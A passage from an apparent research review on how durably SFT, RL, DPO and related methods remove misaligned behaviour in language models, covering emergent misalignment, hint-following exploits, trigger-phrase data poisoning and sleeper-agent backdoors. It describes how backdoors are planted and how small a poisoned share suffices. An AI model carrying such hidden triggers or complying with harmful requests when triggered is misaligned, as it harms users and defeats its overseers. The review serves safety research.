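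Askin and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they controlled pretraining. They trained a model from scratch on artificial sequences in which each task had two acceptable answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They then trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, and the misaligned one for a single combination of subject and task. For a hard task, the misaligned answer spread more widely when it had been more common in pretraining. Some of the pretrained preference had therefore survived the alignment stage, even though the model had learned to give the aligned answer.

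### Misalignment that standard tests miss

A model can look realigned because the test doesn't resemble the data that misaligned it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the system prompt told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

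The remaining 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, from eight questions with 100 answers each across three training runs. Nearly all of the ten came from two of the questions.

Good data was far less effective when mixed with the bad data than when it came afterwards, a difference that counting examples would miss. When insecure code made up 20% of a single fine-tuning set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test but 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt. Raising the share of insecure code to 90% increased the rate under the Python prompt only to 25.0%. In a mixed set, the model can learn to behave badly around code and well elsewhere, and the good examples don't cover the contexts where it misbehaves.

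Dubiński and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting can change when a behaviour appears without preventing the model from learning it. They used a dataset that induces a Hitler persona when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of answers. With it, most of the trained models almost never did so under ordinary conditions, but nearly always did when the inoculation prompt was present. Some harmless prompts with similar wording also brought the persona back.

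Suppressing features inside the network has a similar limit. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained selected internal features while training a model on data that causes emergent misalignment. This prevented most of the misalignment during one pass over the data, but the misalignment returned when training continued under the same constraint. Tests suggested that it returned through routes the selected features didn't cover.

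### Removing a narrow habit

He and colleagues compared SFT and RL on the same behaviour and measured how well each result lasted. They first trained two finished chat models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following hints in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. Of the 2,000 training examples, 80% contained a hint and an answer that followed it.

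The researchers then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 new questions that also contained misleading hints. For SFT, each question came with sound reasoning and the correct answer. For RL, the model wrote four answers to each question, earning a reward for the correct option and a penalty for the one in the hint. The researchers also tested a new form of RL, PEARL, in which the model sometimes has to continue a saved bad answer from partway through. This rewards the model for recovering after it has started to misbehave, which should make the change depend less on the first few tokens.

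The table shows the exploit rate, the share of questions that a model answers correctly without a hint but gets wrong by following the hint when given one. The final durability test used 6,000 examples of worked reasoning unrelated to hints.

| Training | GPT-OSS-20B | After 6,000 reasoning examples | Qwen3-4B | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | Not tested | 19.8% | Not tested |
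| Trained to follow hints | 70.3% | Not tested | 71.9% | Not tested |
| Then SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Then ordinary RL | 6.6% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 5.2% |
| Then PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 4.0% |

The first row is the most relevant to overriding a disposition. Both original models already followed misleading hints fairly often, and SFT on 1,000 examples brought the rate well below that level. The examples therefore undid the recent training and also weakened a tendency the models had before the experiment, although it isn't known whether that tendency came from pretraining or from the developers' post-training.

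Ordinary RL failed to reverse the cheating in Qwen. After learning to cheat, the model rarely answered correctly when a hint was present, so its groups of four answers often contained no better answer to reinforce. A short round of SFT before RL solved this and lowered the exploit rate to 1.3%, but accuracy on questions without hints fell to 40.8%, compared with 53.8% in the original model.

The reasoning examples were less neutral than the design suggests. In the Qwen model where RL had failed, they lowered the exploit rate from 74.8% to 5.2% without any examples aimed at the hints. Training on careful reasoning apparently teaches this model to solve the problem itself, so Qwen's low exploit rates after this training are poor evidence that the earlier suppression was durable.

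In GPT-OSS, the reasoning examples brought some of the behaviour back. PEARL finished with the lowest rate, but the rate roughly doubled whichever of the three methods had been used. PEARL's advantage here seems to come from suppressing the behaviour more initially, not from slowing its return.

Training on contrary examples gives a similar picture. After another 2,000 examples of following hints, the exploit rate in GPT-OSS was 35.5% with SFT, 36.3% with ordinary RL and 21.8% with PEARL. The original model had gone from 26.1% to 70.3% when it first learned to cheat from 2,000 examples. Because the starting rates differ so much, it helps to compare odds:

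| Starting model | Exploit rate before and after about 2,000 contrary examples | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% to 70.3% | 6.7 times |
| After SFT | 5.9% to 35.5% | 8.8 times |
| After ordinary RL | 6.6% to 36.3% | 8.1 times |
| After PEARL | 2.0% to 21.8% | 13.7 times |

By this measure, the methods lowered GPT-OSS's starting odds of showing the habit, but none made it slower to learn the habit again. The comparison is rough because the odds come from averages over many questions, and the two rounds of cheating data may not have used identical settings. PEARL's lead also doesn't hold for every model, since SFT was more durable than PEARL on Qwen against 2,000 contrary examples.

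### Removing a broad tendency

In He and colleagues' second experiment, the unwanted behaviour had no single trigger to train against. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. They then tried to correct the model with 500 general safety examples written by a Claude Opus model, which worked better than the same number from two standard safety datasets.

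| Method | Misaligned answers after correction | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Short SFT, then ordinary RL | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| Short SFT, then PEARL | 1.02% | Under 2% |

The difference in durability is too large for the starting levels to explain. SFT and ordinary RL began with similar rates of misaligned answers, but the odds of a misaligned answer rose more than fourfold after SFT and only about twofold after ordinary RL. They rose even less with PEARL. The unrelated reasoning examples barely changed the rate with any method.

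RL may do better here because the behaviour is varied. A fixed set of safe answers shows the model one good response to each prompt, whereas RL makes it try many responses and penalises different ways of going wrong. In the narrow task, the desired change was much simpler, and 1,000 direct examples specified it well. This explanation fits the results, but He and colleagues tested only one model at length in the broad case.

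RL also worked without the SFT stage here. Ordinary RL alone lowered misalignment to 0.25% and PEARL alone lowered it to 0.13%, compared with 3.15% and 1.02% when a short round of SFT came first. In the narrow experiment, however, ordinary RL worked on Qwen only after SFT. RL probably didn't require SFT here because a model that misbehaves 30% of the time still produces plenty of good answers to reinforce.

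The evidence is mixed on whether safety training is only a few tokens deep. PEARL's recovery training improved durability in the broad case, even compared with a version of ordinary RL that used the same 24 answers per prompt. But in the narrow task on GPT-OSS, SFT on corrections that began partway through a bad answer left an exploit rate of 35.4% after 2,000 contrary examples, almost the same as ordinary SFT. Practice at recovering from a bad start evidently isn't enough on its own to make the trained behaviour durable.

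### Clean preference data after a planted behaviour

Preference training can also remove a behaviour that SFT has planted. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games." The SFT data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Changing 90 of those refusals (2%) made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase.

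The researchers then trained the models on clean preference data about harmlessness, using either DPO or PPO, an RL method that uses a reward model. Compliance fell to nearly zero at every model size. The DPO runs were an easier test because they started from models trained with only 0.5% of the refusals changed (about 22 examples). Both methods also discourage movement away from the starting model, so the optimum described earlier would preserve some trace of the planted behaviour.

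Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training deactivates the behaviour without eliminating it. Their evidence is that planted SFT examples made later attacks easier. In the smallest Qwen model, an attack through DPO alone had to reverse the labels on 2% of the preference pairs to succeed fully. When SFT had already planted the behaviour, reversing 1% or less was nearly enough. Corrupting 5% of the reward model's data had little effect by itself but brought the behaviour out in models also trained on the planted SFT examples.

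These attacks took place during preference training, so they show that the planted examples still mattered when that stage began, but not what remains of the behaviour after clean preference training. To find out, researchers would have to complete that clean training, retrain the model on a few triggered examples, and compare it with a model that had never learned the behaviour.

### Sleeper agents and their replications

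In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger was present. The behaviour persisted through SFT, RL and adversarial training, in which the model trains on prompts designed to provoke the misbehaviour. It persisted most in their largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

Later attempts to reproduce this give conflicting evidence about the role of model size. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes replications on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless chat mostly failed to remove the behaviour, but teaching the model to talk like a pirate removed it from some versions. In one 8-billion-parameter model, neither method worked, even when the researchers updated all the weights at learning rates too high for practical use. They consider their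 results weak evidence that smaller models resist removal more, which is the opposite of the original finding.

The pirate result is a particularly clear case of suppression, because the planted behaviour returned when the researchers tried to make the model stop talking like a pirate. The pirate style had apparently replaced that behaviour without removing what produced it. If the researchers had stopped testing after the pirate training, they would have counted the override as successful.

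A small personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found almost no resistance to removal in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Its author suspects that such models are too simple to learn deceptive patterns, but has little confidence in this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did resist removal, so a sharp size threshold is unlikely unless it lies between 7 and 8 billion parameters.

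How the behaviour was planted may matter more than model size. The resistant Llama model learned it from 37 million tokens, while Sanderson and colleagues planted theirs with at most 90 examples. Their clean preference data also directly covered harmful requests, the kind of prompt on which their models misbehaved. Ordinary helpful chat provides much less training signal for changing a rare response to an arbitrary trigger. This would match the earlier contrast between triggered compliance and triggered gibberish in the pretraining experiments.

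### Rewarding good behaviour before harmful training

RL can also strengthen good behaviour in advance, so that later training has more to override. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They generated realistic conversations in 12 subjects, such as medicine, law and engineering, that called for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. These conversations made up 5% of the data in an RL run, and the rest was standard RL data. A comparison run used only the standard data, with the same total computation.

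The model trained on the beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on three. In another run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating at coding tasks. Narrow good behaviour spread to other situations, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

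The same prompts can have very different effects on a disposition depending on what is rewarded. When the researchers kept the multi-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas seven did with the original reward.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice to see how well the good behaviour lasted. The table shows how far its scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1, compared with a model trained without RL.

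| Test | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model still learned to give bad medical advice, but much less of the bad behaviour spread to other subjects. This suggests that a disposition can become harder to override without the model losing its ability to learn from new examples. However, the comparison model had no RL at all, so the protection may come from RL in general rather than from the 5% devoted to beneficial traits, as the researchers acknowledge.

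A test with harmful prompts compared the model trained on beneficial traits with a proper control, a model given the same amount of standard RL. A prompt asking for bad medical guidance lowered the control's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the other model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt asking for careful guidance, so the model trained on beneficial traits hadn't simply become less responsive to prompts. The test isolates an effect of the added data on resistance to harmful prompts, which may not predict resistance to fine-tuning.

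Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably protect a model from becoming misaligned through later fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, and versions with and without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. When they used RL to reward bad answers from the reasoning model o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more under RL because the model learns from its own answers.

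### Durability per example

Only He and colleagues counted both the examples that removed a behaviour and those that brought it back. In the narrow task, using SFT on GPT-OSS, 2,000 contrary examples restored about half of the planted exploit rate after 1,000 corrective examples, or two for each corrective example. In the broad task, with the same method and model, 18,000 insecure-code examples restored about half of the planted misalignment after 500 safety examples, or 36 for each safety example.

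The 18-fold difference mostly reflects how directly the contrary data bears on the behaviour, so it doesn't mean that a general safety example is 18 times as powerful as a targeted correction. The cheating examples demonstrated the exact behaviour being tested, while insecure code affects answers to everyday questions only indirectly. The original insecure-code dataset also has only 6,000 examples, so the 18,000 presumably include repeats.

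In the broad task, RL gave more durable results per prompt than SFT. After the same 18,000 contrary examples, ordinary RL had kept misalignment to about a fifth of the planted rate, PEARL to less than a fifteenth, and SFT to half. But RL generates and scores several answers for each prompt, so counting prompts understates the amount of training. In the narrow task, ordinary RL's results were no more durable than SFT's, even per prompt.

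We can't yet place DPO on this scale, because Sanderson and colleagues measured the behaviour after clean training but not how many new examples would restore it. The OpenAI experiment doesn't give a ratio either, since it reports a share of an RL run and a single round of harmful fine-tuning. A fair comparison would first use each method to bring the same model to the same low rate of misbehaviour, then add contrary examples in steps until the behaviour returned. Without the matched starting point, the method that suppresses a behaviour most will tend to look the most durable, even if the behaviour returns just as fast.
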